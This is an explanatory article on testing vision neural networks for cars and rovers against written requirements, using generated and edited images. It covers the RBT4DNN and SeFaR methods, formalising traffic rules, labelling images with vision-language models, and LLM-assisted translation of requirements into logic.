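# Testing vision models against written requirements with generated images

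## How testing against a requirement differs from testing against pixel changes

Cars, aircraft and planetary rovers increasingly use perception DNNs, deep neural networks that turn camera images into labels, object positions or control signals such as steering and acceleration. Engineers commonly judge such a network by its accuracy on labelled images, or by whether its output stays the same when they change the pixels slightly. Requirements-based testing starts from a written rule. For a self-driving car, the rule might be "if a vehicle is within 10 meters, in front, and in the same lane, do not accelerate". The tester gathers many images to which the rule applies, runs the network on them and counts how often its output breaks the rule.

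Datasets often contain too few images of rare scenes to test a network against a requirement about them. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to create these images from the requirement's text. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) edits images of this kind one feature at a time, such as the colour of the vehicle or the background, while the requirement still applies, to find which changes make a network fail.

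A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018 shows how perception can fail on an unusual scene. A self-driving test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, travelling at about 45 mph at night, struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the vehicle's log and reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. From radar data, it classified her as a vehicle. From lidar, which measures distance with laser light, it classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then switched between the two several times, and classified her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact. Each change of label erased her tracking history, so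 the software kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

The crash is an imperfect example of a camera network going wrong, because the labels in the log came from radar and lidar, the software delayed braking for a full second while it checked the hazard, and the NTSB gave the probable cause as an operator distracted by her phone. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have recognised the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That claim concerns only one scene, and leaves open how the software would treat a man pushing a pram, or the same woman in heavy rain. A rule such as "if there is a pedestrian in the path, label it as a pedestrian" covers all of these scenes, and Mozumder and colleagues tested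 a rule of this kind on the perception network of a NASA rover.

### Why an image has no obvious oracle

A test needs an input and a test oracle, the rule that decides whether an output passes or fails. The oracle is easy to write for much ordinary software. For example, a sorting routine passes on any list if it returns the same items in order. Nobody can write a similar rule for checking the acceleration a network outputs for a picture of a road. If engineers had a formula that computed the correct acceleration from the pixels, they wouldn't need the network. They train a network because they have only examples of correct answers, and a new image has no correct answer attached.

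People can label each new image by hand, which is slow and expensive. Testers have two cheaper options. They can take an image whose correct answer they know, change it in a way that should not affect the answer, and check that the model's output stays the same. Software engineers call this a metamorphic test. Testers can also use a written requirement as a partial oracle. Under the vehicle-in-front rule, any positive acceleration is wrong when a vehicle is close ahead, although the rule does not give the correct value for any image.

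Sanjit Seshia and colleagues classified these options as "input-output robustness" and "input-output relation", and Mozumder and colleagues adopted the classification in 2025. Most of the literature on testing neural networks concerns robustness, mostly to pixel changes.

### Robustness to pixel changes

To a network, an image is a list of numbers. The driving images in the RBT4DNN experiments measure 900 by 256 pixels with three colour channels, which makes 691,200 numbers, and it is convenient to scale each to lie between 0 and 1. Write x for the original image, x' for an altered one and N for the network. The network is robust at x if

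N(x') = N(x) for every x' with ||x' − x|| ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a distance between images. A common choice is the largest change to any single number; another is Euclidean distance, which squares all the changes, adds them up and takes the square root. The small number ε ("epsilon") is the maximum distance allowed between x and x', and the images within that distance form a ball around x. Researchers working with colour images often set ε to 8/255, or about 0.03, when they use the largest-change distance. A person can hardly see changes of that size, but some of them make an ordinary network change its answer, which drew researchers to the subject. When the output is a continuous quantity such as acceleration, testers allow a small difference between the outputs instead of requiring them to be equal.

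Blur, noise and brightness changes can alter many pixels by a large amount, so they fall outside such a small ball. Testers define each of these common corruptions by a formula with a severity setting. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) scores a classifier by the fraction of labelled images it still classifies correctly under a given mixture of corruptions, such as blur at level 2 and contrast at level 4. Three corruptions with six levels each (counting "none" as a level) give 216 mixtures, so the tool runs only the tests with one or two corruptions and predicts the scores for three or four. This requires 60 to 80% fewer runs of the network, with an aggregate error below 7%. Arif and colleagues call blur and zoom "semantic" perturbations, but Mozumder and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for attributes of the scene itself that a person can name, such as the colour of a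 vehicle or a dust storm.

Two images can fall under the same requirement even when their pixels differ greatly. In the vehicle-in-front example, suppose that a black sedan is eight meters ahead in the same lane and the network correctly holds the car's speed. If a bright green truck replaces the sedan, a vehicle is still close ahead, so the car still must not accelerate. But black paint has values of perhaps 0.1 in all three colour channels, while bright green paint might reach 0.7 in the green channel. Some pixel values therefore change by 0.6, about nineteen times the usual ε, which puts the second image outside any small ball around the first.

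A larger ε makes the problem worse. Grey asphalt has values of around 0.4, so replacing the sedan with road changes its pixels by only about 0.3. Any ball large enough to include the green truck therefore also includes the empty road, where the car is free to accelerate, and the robustness condition would require the network to behave as if the sedan were still there. The same ball contains a uniformly grey picture with no road in it, since every value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the middle. Euclidean distance has the same problem. With these values, a pixel adds 0.36 to the squared distance when black turns to green and 0.27 when black turns to asphalt, and the truck covers more pixels than the sedan did. By either measure, the empty road, where the right answer may differ, is closer to the original than the scene with the green truck, where the rule requires the same behaviour.

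Small pixel changes can matter too. A distant traffic light may occupy thirty pixels, so the Euclidean distance between an image where it is red and the same image where it is green is small, but the correct action changes from stopping to going.

Mozumder and colleagues explain that directly describing the right set of images, rather than allowing small pixel changes to an existing image, fails for a phrase as simple as "in the same lane" because the description would have to cover solid, dashed and double lines, worn paint, curved lanes, and every combination of lighting and reflective road surface. RBT4DNN instead has a model learn from examples which images go with which phrases.

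### Three definitions

Mozumder and colleagues set out three conditions in their 2026 paper, and the differences between them decide what a failed test means.

The condition closest to pixel robustness is semantic-feature robustness. Let F be a set of semantic features, and let Δ(x, f) be the image that results from changing feature f in image x. The network is robust to these features if

N(x) = N(Δ(x, f)) for every image x and every feature f in F.

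Changing the feature must not change the output. A handwritten 3 remains a 3 when its strokes get thicker, so a network that reads digits should still classify it as a 3. The definition no longer limits how far the pixels can differ from the original image, so a green truck now counts as a legitimate variation on a black sedan.

But this condition doesn't require the output to be correct. A network that outputs the same positive acceleration for every image satisfies semantic-feature robustness for every feature, and pixel robustness for every ε, because its output never changes. It would also drive into the back of every vehicle it meets. A more believable case is a network that sets its acceleration by the traffic light alone. Its output stays the same when testers repaint the vehicle ahead in any colour, but that output is wrong whenever the light is green.

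A functional requirement supplies what is missing. It has a precondition, which picks out the scenes to which it applies, and a postcondition, which limits the outputs allowed in those scenes:

pre(x) ⇒ post(N(x)) for every image x.

The arrow means "implies", and an implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. On an empty road the precondition is false, so any output passes. When a vehicle is close ahead in the lane, the postcondition requires an acceleration of zero or less, and the network that responds only to the traffic light fails because it accelerates when the light is green.

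The requirement is more lenient than robustness in one respect. A network that slows gently behind a sedan and brakes harder behind a truck violates strict semantic-feature robustness because its output changes, but it still meets the vehicle-in-front rule and may even be driving better. A functional requirement also covers only part of the desired behavior. A network that brakes on every image always meets the vehicle-in-front rule, so testers need other rules to catch it, such as one from the same set that requires the car to accelerate when its light is green and no vehicle is close ahead.

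SeFaR combines the two ideas. A model that meets the requirement on an image must go on meeting it after a change to some feature that is irrelevant to the precondition:

(pre(x) ⇒ post(N(x))) ⇒ (pre(Δ(x, f)) ⇒ post(N(Δ(x, f)))) for every image x and every feature f in F_φ.

Here φ stands for the requirement, and F_φ contains only the features that have no bearing on its precondition. The formula is violated only when the network meets the requirement on the original image, the edited image satisfies the precondition, and the network's output on the edited image breaks the postcondition. If the network was already failing on the original, a failure on the edited image does not count as a violation. Nor does it count if the edit accidentally removed the vehicle, because the requirement no longer applies.

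Edits are restricted to features that are irrelevant to the requirement, so the allowed edits differ between requirements. Mozumder and colleagues give the example of a rule against passing a stopped school bus. Turning the bus into a sedan would be harmless under the vehicle-in-front rule, but here it removes the object the rule is about. SeFaR does not check for this automatically and relies on domain experts to choose features that do not interfere with the requirement.

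SeFaR's condition is logically weaker than the functional requirement. A network that meets the requirement on every possible image also meets it on the edited ones, so it satisfies the condition. But a network that always accelerates satisfies the condition too, because it never meets the requirement when a vehicle is close ahead and so has no correct behaviour there for an edit to change. The condition is therefore useful only together with a direct test of the requirement. In practice, SeFaR starts from seed images on which the model under test already behaves correctly, and a network that always accelerated would provide no seed images with a vehicle ahead.

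The combined condition helps trace a failure to its cause. If a network accelerates towards a green truck in a generated image, the cause may be the truck, the shadows, or a building at the side of the road. If the same network held its speed on a seed image that differs only in the vehicle, there are far fewer possible causes. In the SeFaR experiments, the driving network obeyed the rule on all the seed images but broke it on 25.5% of the edited images in which a green truck replaced the vehicle ahead.

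### What pixel tests and simulators do better

Requirement tests with generated images lack some things that pixel tests have, most importantly an exact description of what they test. Anyone can check whether an image is within distance ε of the original by subtracting their pixel values, but no such calculation can determine whether an image shows the same scene with a green truck in it.

An exact set also makes proof possible. For example, an artificial neuron might compute 2a − b from two pixel values, a and b, and output the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3, the output is at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and at most 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1 for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range. Verification tools compute bounds like these for a whole network, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the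 highest possible score for every other label, the tool has proved that no image in the ball changes the answer. The bounds loosen with each layer, which makes large networks hard to verify.

SeFaR cannot guarantee that a model will pass on every possible edit, because its Δ is a request to an image-editing model, which returns a different picture each time. Mozumder and colleagues drew ten edits per seed image for each feature. Passing all ten is evidence that the model would pass on an eleventh, but it isn't proof. The editing model may also damage the scene, so someone has to check, for example, that the vehicle is still within ten meters. In pixel testing, the original label can serve as the oracle with almost no extra work, because a slight blur doesn't change what a photograph of a truck shows.

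Driving simulators are an older way of testing whole scenes. In Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes, a tester can leave some details to chance, such as the distance and angle of a car in the lane ahead. The computer then samples as many specific scenes from the description as the tester wants, and a simulator renders them. Because the program placed the car, the tester knows its exact distance and therefore whether the precondition holds. A simulator can also continue a scene over time, so if the network accelerates, the tester can see whether a collision follows, which a single generated image cannot show.

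Mozumder and colleagues point out that simulator tests are limited by the realism of the rendering and the parameters the simulator exposes, while failures in service often come from changes in weather, lighting or terrain that no parameter describes. For example, someone has to model a Martian dust storm before a simulator can show one. An image-editing model can add the storm from a text description, but the result may not look realistic. Other researchers have combined the approaches by laying out the scene in a simulator and using a generative model to make it look real.

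Requirement testing also still uses simulators. The driving network that both RBT4DNN and SeFaR test was trained on images from CARLA, a driving simulator. The dataset for the vehicle-in-front experiments contains 10,885 images, all from one simulated town. The other SeFaR datasets are real photographs taken by a NASA test rover on a campus and by rovers on Mars.

### The generative models behind the tests

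Diffusion models produce the images. During training, the developer adds varying amounts of random noise to real pictures, and a network learns to estimate how to remove it. To make a new picture, the computer starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time until a clean image remains. Different starting noise leads to a different image. A language component converts a text prompt into numbers, which the network uses at each step to steer the image toward what the prompt describes, such as a street with a green truck. Most current systems are latent diffusion models, which work on a compressed version of the image and expand the result into pixels at the end. This saves a great deal of computation. An editing model takes an existing image and an instruction and returns a changed version of the image.

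A general-purpose diffusion model is trained on all sorts of photographs, so the road scenes it generates may not match the view from a particular windshield camera. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of suitable images, narrows the gap. Mozumder and colleagues (2025) used Flux, which has 12 billion parameters. Retraining all of them would take a lot of computation, so they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small correction. Where the model has a large table of numbers W, LoRA uses W + BA, in which B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the correction has about 131,000 numbers to learn, less than 1% as many. Such a small correction can be trained on fewer images, which helps when a precondition describes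 a scene that rarely occurs in the data.

Developers train vision-language models (VLMs) on large collections of images paired with text, until a photograph of a truck and the phrase "a truck" have similar internal representations. Many VLMs can do visual question answering (VQA), which means replying in words to a question about an image. Mozumder and colleagues asked such a model whether an object in a picture had feathers, or whether a person wore eyeglasses, and told it to answer only yes or no. SeFaR uses one to compare a seed image with its edited version and list what has changed. A VLM is also a neural network, and it can be wrong about what is in a picture, just as the model under test can.

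## Turning a written requirement into a test that a machine can check

The vehicle-in-front rule comes from a traffic law that specifies no distance. The Code of Virginia's section *Following too closely* (§46.2-816) forbids a driver to follow another vehicle "more closely than is reasonable and prudent", given the speed of both vehicles, the traffic and the state of the road. Courts apply that standard case by case. In *William Bell Lillibridge v. City of Newport News* (1999), for example, a driver appealed his conviction, arguing that the evidence did not show he had followed too closely under the circumstances. A program that marks thousands of images as pass or fail needs a more definite rule.

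### From the law to a rule about one image

Mozumder and colleagues wrote a rule weaker than the full law, so that anyone who broke the rule would also be breaking the law. They started from the Virginia driver's manual, which gives a safe gap as two, three or four seconds of travel. At 25 mph a car covers about 11 meters per second, so even a two-second gap is 22 meters long. The rule applies only when the vehicle ahead is within 10 meters, well inside that gap. Its precondition is therefore stricter than the law's, meaning that it covers fewer scenes. Its postcondition is looser because it only forbids speeding up, whereas a driver that close should normally brake to open up the gap.

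In symbols, the two choices are

pre_test ⇒ pre_law and post_law ⇒ post_test.

Suppose a network breaks the test's rule on some image. The image satisfies pre_test, so the law also applies to the scene. The output breaks post_test, and post_test allows everything the law allows, so the output also breaks post_law.

The argument holds only if the car is moving at a reasonable speed, which the rule does not specify. Ten meters is a two-second gap at 5 meters per second, or about 11 mph, and below that speed a lawful driver can be closer. For example, a car may be waiting three meters behind another at a red light. When the light changes, the first car pulls away, and the second starts to move once the gap reaches six meters. The second car breaks the rule because it accelerates with a vehicle less than 10 meters ahead in the same lane, but few people would call this following too closely. Failures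 on images of slow queues therefore need review before anyone reports them as violations of the law.

The rule also misses a lot of bad driving. At 60 mph, a car 15 meters behind a truck has a gap of about half a second, but the rule does not apply because the truck is more than 10 meters away. If a car is travelling at 20 mph towards a stopped vehicle eight meters ahead, a network that holds the car's speed passes the test, even though the car will hit the vehicle in less than a second. A high pass rate shows that the network rarely makes one gross mistake, but it is weak evidence that the network keeps a safe distance.

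### The template and the glossary

RBT4DNN accepts a requirement only in the form "If precondition, then the LC shall postcondition", where the LC, or "learned component", is the network under test. With this fixed wording, a program can separate the precondition from the postcondition without interpreting the sentence.

The precondition must consist of glossary terms joined by "and", "or" and "not". Each term names one semantic feature, which is either present or absent. A term can have more than one wording so that sentences read naturally. For example, "has feathers" and "feathers" are the same term, and the second fits a list such as "has a beak, feathers, and wings".

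In the vehicle-in-front rule, all the terms have to be true of the same vehicle. Written out, the precondition is

pre(x) = image x contains a vehicle v such that v is within 10 meters, and v is in front, and v is in the same lane.

All three terms must be true of the same vehicle, so an image with one car eight meters away in the next lane and another thirty meters ahead in the same lane does not satisfy the description. A "no" at the start also applies to the whole description. Another driving requirement applies when "no vehicle is in front, in the same lane, and within 10 meters". It still applies if a truck is forty meters ahead in the same lane, because the truck has only two of the three properties.

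When some features exclude one another, mentioning one rules out the rest, which keeps the sentences short. For example, "black hair" also means "not brown hair", "not blond hair" and "not bald". This works only if the features really are exclusive. A glossary that treated lanes as exclusive would have no good description for a vehicle halfway through a lane change.

The other shorthand is for distance. The glossary divides distance into ranges, and "within 10 meters" stands for "within 4 meters, or between 4 and 7 meters, or between 7 and 10 meters". A tester can set the limit at 7 or 10 meters without further work, but would have to relabel the images to set it at 8.

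### Postconditions as predicates

The postcondition becomes a predicate, a short expression that is true or false of the network's output. Mozumder and colleagues derived seven driving requirements, S1 to S7, from sections of the Virginia code. S1 is the vehicle-in-front rule. The table lists all seven with two examples from other datasets, C4 about photographs of faces and I1 about photographs of animals. Positive steering values turn the car left.

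| Requirement | Precondition | Predicate on the output |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | A vehicle is within 10 meters, in front, and in the same lane | acceleration ≤ 0 |
| S2 | A red or yellow light controls the car's lane | acceleration < 0 |
| S3 | A green light controls the car's lane, and no vehicle is in front, in the same lane, and within 10 meters | acceleration > 0 |
| S4 | The car is in the rightmost lane and not in an intersection | steering ≥ 0 |
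| S5 | The car is in the leftmost lane and not in an intersection | steering ≤ 0 |
| S6 | A vehicle is in the lane to the left and within 7 meters | steering ≤ 0 |
| S7 | A vehicle is in the lane to the right and within 7 meters | steering ≥ 0 |
| C4 | The person is wearing eyeglasses and has wavy hair | label is "eyeglasses" |
| I1 | The single real animal has feathers, wings, a beak, and two legs | label is one of 59 kinds of bird |

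The bird requirement is loose in the same way as S1. The photographs come from ImageNet, a dataset with a thousand categories. WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, classes 59 of these categories as birds. A network can label a hen as a pelican and still pass, because it only has to recognise a bird as some kind of bird. The words "single real animal" in the precondition exclude flocks and paintings.

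A predicate that checks whether a continuous output is above zero gives the same result for small and large violations. The driving network's mean squared error was 0.331 for acceleration and 0.010 for steering, so its typical errors were about 0.58 and 0.1 in the units of each output. An acceleration of 0.01 fails S1 just as an acceleration of 3 does, even though 0.01 is far smaller than the network's typical error. Testers can separate the two cases by recording how far above zero each failing output is.

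Some of the predicates are also stricter than the law, so a violation doesn't prove that the network would drive illegally. On a road that bends to the left, a car in the leftmost lane has to steer left to stay in its lane, which breaks S5. The network passed S4 to S7 on at least 99.7% of generated images, so bends evidently caused little trouble in these tests, but they could cause more on a winding road. S3 requires acceleration at a green light, even if the car is already travelling at the speed limit.

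Other kinds of network need different predicates. The pedestrian rule for the NASA rover applies to an object detector. For the Mars photographs, Mozumder and colleagues use a network that assigns a terrain type to each part of the image and must label big rocks as big rocks. The tester has to decide what counts as success. If the predicate requires only a "pedestrian" label somewhere in the image, a detector that misses the person but labels a tree "pedestrian" still passes.

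### Labelling images with glossary terms

RBT4DNN relies on examples of what "in the same lane" looks like, so it first labels each training image with the glossary terms that are true of it. It then fine-tunes an image generator for a given precondition, using the images whose terms satisfy that precondition. Mozumder and colleagues labelled images with three automatic methods and compared the labels from one of them with labels from people.

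For handwritten digits, the paper reuses software that measures each digit's thickness, slant and height. The software fits a parallelogram around the digit and takes the slant from the angle of the sides. The paper then divides each measurement into ranges with names such as "very thick" or "very right leaning". This method needs very little computation per image and always gives the same answer, but it works only for features that can be calculated with a formula. People also have to choose the cut-off points, and two digits that look alike can fall on different sides of a cut-off.

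The driving images come with scene graphs. In a scene graph, each object in the scene, such as a car, a lane or a traffic signal, is a point, and labelled links record how the objects relate. A program starts at the car that carries the camera, follows every path through the graph that does not loop back on itself, and turns each path into a glossary term. Suppose that the graph contains these three links:

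- the camera car is in lane 1
- lane 2 is to the left of lane 1
- car 17 is in lane 2

The program infers that car 17 is in the lane to the left. If there is no lane to the right of the camera car's lane, the program adds that the camera car is in the rightmost lane. The driving requirements depend most on spatial relations, which a graph represents explicitly.

The graph is the hard part to get. A simulator provides the position of every object, but for real photographs another network usually has to infer the objects and distances, and its mistakes end up in the labels. Distances near the edge of a range are a problem even with good data. Mozumder and colleagues point out that people find it hard to tell 9.5 meters from 10.5 in an image, yet the two distances get different labels.

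The most general method is to ask a VLM a yes/no question for each glossary term. Anyone who can phrase the question can add a term. The number of questions grows with both the dataset and the glossary, so 10,000 images and 40 terms require 400,000 questions. The model also has to answer yes or no when the right answer is "partly". VLMs are weaker on layout than on objects, and Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025) say in *Fighting AI with AI* that these models still struggle to extract complex spatial relationships from images. They are therefore better suited to feathers and eyeglasses than to the three terms in the vehicle-in-front rule.

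Mozumder and colleagues compared a VLM with human labellers using CelebA-HQ, a dataset of celebrity portraits with human labels for 40 features. They fine-tuned one set of generators on the VLM's labels and another on the human ones. The average precondition match was almost the same, 95.2% with the VLM's labels and 95.5% with the human ones, but the test results differed more. In all six face requirements, a network must recognise that someone is wearing eyeglasses while the person's hair, or something else about them, varies. With human labels, the network's pass rate fell below 90% on two of the six, the ones about brown hair and hats. With the VLM's labels, it also fell below 90% on the ones about mustaches and baldness. The same network's pass rate can therefore depend on whether a VLM or people labelled the generators' training images.

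Some of the human labels were wrong. The researchers trained a separate yes/no classifier for each glossary term to check images automatically. The classifiers averaged 94.5% accuracy, but the one for "wavy hair" reached only 70.8%. On held-out photographs that people had labelled as showing both eyeglasses and wavy hair, the classifiers agreed with the labels only 54.6% of the time. The researchers looked at ten of the photographs where the classifiers and labels disagreed. The labels were wrong for five of them, since one person had no glasses and four did not have wavy hair. Because these ten photographs were picked for disagreement, they cannot give the error rate of the whole dataset, but they show that a classifier may score poorly because of errors in the labels it learned from.

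For images that satisfied a precondition according to their labels, the classifiers' agreement with the labels averaged 98.8% for digits, 94.8% for driving scenes and 85.2% for faces. The gap is partly due to the subject, since a thick pen stroke is easier to define than wavy hair. A team that writes its own glossary can avoid some of the problem by leaving out terms that people would often disagree on.

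### When the test shows that the requirement is wrong

S2 requires the car to decelerate if a red or yellow light controls its lane. The driving network broke this requirement on a large share of the generated images. Mozumder and colleagues inspected failing images and found that a red light did control the lane, so the images satisfied the precondition, but the light was so far down the road that a sensible driver might not be braking yet. The requirement was at least partly at fault, because it doesn't distinguish between a light 20 meters away and one 200 meters away.

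They suggest adding "within 25 meters" to the description of the light. A car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 meters per second) that has to stop within 25 meters must slow by 13.4² / (2 × 25), or about 3.6 meters per second every second, which is firm braking. At 45 mph the figure is about 8, close to the limit of ordinary tires on a dry road. A network that has not started to brake at that distance is almost certainly wrong, so the revised rule would produce far fewer doubtful failures. Like the vehicle-in-front rule, it would also miss milder faults, in this case braking that starts too late for comfort.

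S2 has a problem with stationary cars as well as with distance. A car that has already stopped at the line cannot slow down further, so the correct output is zero, which fails the test if "decelerate" means an acceleration below zero. "Not accelerate" would be a better postcondition for a stationary car, but a single image may not show whether the car is moving.

Changing a requirement after seeing the failures is risky because almost any network can pass if the precondition is narrow enough. The braking calculation justifies a limit independently of how this network performed, but a better pass rate at 25 meters would not by itself justify choosing that distance. Keeping the original requirement and its results on record lets a reviewer see what changed.

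Tests of three ImageNet classifiers exposed a different gap in the wording of one requirement. Under it, a classifier shall label a single real animal with an exoskeleton, antennae and six legs as some kind of insect. The classifiers produced 932 failures between them, 36.3% of which were common to all three. In the common failures, the most frequent wrong labels were "cardoon" and "daisy", both large, showy flowers. One of the images shows a moth sitting on a daisy. The precondition excludes a second animal but allows a prominent flower, so a classifier that can give only one label has to choose between the insect and the flower. Whether "daisy" is a fault depends on what the classifier is for, and Mozumder and colleagues leave that judgement to its developer.

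### Letting a language model propose the formal version

In all of these examples, a person wrote the requirement in the template. Most real requirements start as ordinary English, and Mavridou and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center propose using a large language model (LLM) to help translate them. They call this part of their proposal REACT, for Requirements Engineering with AI for Consistency and Testing. Because an English sentence often has several meanings, the LLM writes several versions in restricted English, whose grammar allows each sentence only one meaning. The tool then finds concrete scenarios where the versions differ and shows them to the engineer, who accepts or rejects each scenario until one version remains.

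Their example is a requirement for a NASA rover. Once the rover is on a designated path, it shall continue to move and complete the segment by reaching a traffic cone. One possible reading is that the rover must reach the cone eventually, whatever it does in between. Another is that it must stay on the path until it gets there. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, these are

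G(on_path → F cone) and G(on_path → (on_path U cone)),

where G means "always", F "eventually" and U "until". A rover that leaves the path, drives around a puddle and then reaches the cone satisfies the first formula and breaks the second. An engineer who has never seen temporal logic can say whether that behaviour is acceptable.

After the engineer chooses a sentence, REACT would pass it to FRET, a NASA tool that converts restricted English into logic. REACT would then check the full set of requirements for contradictions and produce test cases. Mavridou and colleagues call their work a research idea paper and report no measurements of REACT's performance.

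*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports experiments with 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. LLMs were good at identifying the individual conditions but poor at combining them into a correct formula, especially when a sentence only implied the timing. Restricted English seems to help. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) describes an earlier project in which translating requirements into FRET's restricted English first gave more accurate formulas than translating them straight into logic. AeroReq2LTL, an aerospace tool, combines a template with a dictionary that defines each technical term precisely, much like RBT4DNN's glossary. A May 2026 conference talk, *Automated ITL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements*, reported 85% precision and 88% recall for the tool, so roughly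 one in seven of its formulas was wrong.

The closest test of REACT's central idea is *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, April 2026). It presents ARTEMIS, which, like REACT, has an LLM write candidates in restricted English and asks the user to accept or reject example sequences. ARTEMIS chooses sequences that about half of the remaining candidates allow, so either answer removes about half of them. In one autopilot requirement, the system shall "latch" a pull-up maneuver, which could mean acting immediately, at the next step or at some later time. ARTEMIS narrowed nine candidates for that phrase to one with three questions, whereas an older method that compares candidates in pairs could need eight.

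Mendoza and colleagues tried ARTEMIS on 218 requirements from five real projects, including a medical ventilator and an aircraft autopilot. No requirement took more than 11 questions, while the older method needed up to 93. However, a program answered the questions instead of engineers, using a formula an expert had already approved, so the experiment measured how many questions the method needs, not how often people answer them correctly. The researchers also added expert-written formulas to the candidates so that a correct one was available. Without them, the LLM failed to produce an acceptable formula within 1,000 attempts for 31 of the 218 requirements (14.22%). In such a case, an engineer who keeps rejecting bad candidates may end up with a wrong one that the questions didn't rule out.

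Even with a correct formula, testing a camera network requires deciding which images meet each condition. ARTEMIS can settle whether "latch" means now or later, but its formulas treat each basic condition as already true or false. In the rover example, Mavridou and colleagues judge whether a condition holds using CLIP, a VLM that scores how well an image fits a caption. They count "on path" as true when the score is above 0.4. Someone still has to choose that threshold and check it against images, just as someone has to decide which images show a vehicle within 10 meters, in front, and in the same lane.

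## Choosing which features of the scene may vary

The vehicle-in-front rule specifies only where one vehicle is. The vehicle can be a sedan or a bus of any colour, and the road can run through a forest or past office blocks. Nobody can test every variation, so a tester has to choose which features to vary. SeFaR records the choice in feature trees, which run from general features, such as the background, to specific ones, such as green paint.

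### How a feature tree works

To build the trees for the vehicle-in-front rule, a tester starts with two broad things that can change, the vehicle ahead and the background, and divides each into narrower features. In the notation that Mozumder and colleagues devised, the result is

```
Background = or(ManMade, Natural, _)
VehicleInFront = or(Color, Type, _)
Color = or(Blue, Green, Black, _)
Type = xor(Sedan, Truck, Bus, _)
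```

Each line divides the feature on the left into the features in parentheses. The word "or" means that any combination of them may be present. For example, a vehicle has both a type and a colour, and a two-tone car can be both black and green. The word "xor", short for "exclusive or", means that at most one may be present. For example, no vehicle is both a truck and a bus.

The underscore is a placeholder for unnamed features. Under Type, it could cover motorcycles and tractors. It also makes SeFaR look for new features when its VLM compares a seed image with an edited one, which is how SeFaR added teal to the list of colours. If a line has no underscore, SeFaR looks only for the features listed. For Martian weather, these are dust storms, strong winds and sun glare.

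A feature that never appears inside parentheses is the root of a tree, so these four lines define two trees, rooted at VehicleInFront and Background. The lines must not form a loop, so every tree is finite.

Feature trees can share branches. Mozumder and colleagues also define VehicleToLeft, for a vehicle in the neighbouring lane, and give it the same Type and Color branches as VehicleInFront. "Green" alone could then refer to either vehicle, so SeFaR identifies a feature by its full path from the root, such as VehicleInFront:Color:Green. Sharing branches saves work but causes problems when one name has two meanings. "Natural" appears under Background for the road scenes and under SurfaceElements for the Mars photographs. If a tester added a line dividing Natural into tree density and lighting, tree density would also become a feature of the Mars photographs. Using two different names would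 avoid this.

A product combines two paths. The product of VehicleInFront:Type:Truck and VehicleInFront:Color:Green is a green truck. Testers need products because a network can handle green sedans and black trucks but still fail on green trucks.

Mozumder and colleagues adapted the notation from the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a standard way of describing categories and their relations. In OWL, an expert can state that every vehicle has exactly one type. SeFaR's smaller language cannot express this, because "xor" also allows a vehicle to have none of the listed types. The names have no meaning of their own in either language. A written description outside the tree explains what each name covers, such as whether "green" includes the wheels, and SeFaR uses it to write the instruction for the image-editing model.

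### Features that change the precondition

SeFaR may only vary features that are irrelevant to the precondition. When testing the rule against passing a stopped school bus, for example, it can't turn the bus into a sedan. Changing the bus's colour may also be unsuitable, because American school buses are yellow and a green one may no longer be clearly a school bus.

Mozumder and colleagues assume that the features in the chosen trees do not appear in the requirement, but an expert would judge this better than a comparison of names. The vehicle-in-front rule mentions a vehicle in front, so comparing names would rule out the whole VehicleInFront tree, even though changing the vehicle's colour does no harm. It would also accept some features that cause problems when varied.

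Adding a traffic-light pole to the scene may change whether a requirement applies. Requirement S5 forbids the car to steer left when it is in the leftmost lane and "not in an intersection". While testing S5, SeFaR found that adding a traffic-light pole to the background often made the network fail. S5 doesn't mention poles, but drivers mostly see them at intersections. If the pole is 30 meters ahead, the car is still outside the intersection. But if the editing model draws the pole beside the car, with a signal hanging overhead, the picture may show a car that has already entered the intersection, where turning left can be correct. This is an inference from the wording of S5. Mozumder and colleagues treat the pole as a legitimate background change, and the failures they report may well be genuine. However, "traffic-light pole" doesn't specify where the pole stands, so someone would have to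 check the images.

The pole also shows how the placeholder can conflict with the irrelevance rule. An expert approved the general feature, Background, before testing began, but the VLM added the pole later, so the expert had no chance to consider it. Each new feature needs the same check as the original ones before SeFaR uses it in more edits.

Changing the type of the vehicle ahead can also change how far away it appears. A sedan is about 1.8 meters wide and a large truck about 2.5, and an object's width in a photograph is proportional to its real width divided by its distance. If the seed image shows a sedan eight meters away and the editing model draws a truck that fills the same outline, the truck's width implies a distance of 8 × 2.5 / 1.8 = 11.1 meters, which is outside the 10-meter limit. The point where the tires meet the road still implies eight meters, so the two cues conflict.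 A tester can reduce the problem by using seed images in which the vehicle is well inside the limit, or by asking for a truck that is larger in the picture.

Some changes keep the precondition true but make the postcondition wrong. S3 requires the car to accelerate when its light is green and no vehicle is close ahead. If an edit to the background puts a child in the road, the precondition still holds and a network that brakes is right, but SeFaR would record a failure. The requirement is at fault because it doesn't mention pedestrians, so the tester can either rule them out in the precondition or keep them out of the edits. The expert has to check both that the precondition still holds after a change and that the required output is still correct.

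Mozumder and colleagues add the practical condition that the seed image must contain the thing to be changed. They varied the vehicle in front only for the vehicle-in-front rule, because the other driving requirements do not guarantee that there is one. Under S3, for example, telling the editing model to repaint the vehicle ahead could lead it to add a vehicle to an empty road, which would make the precondition false.

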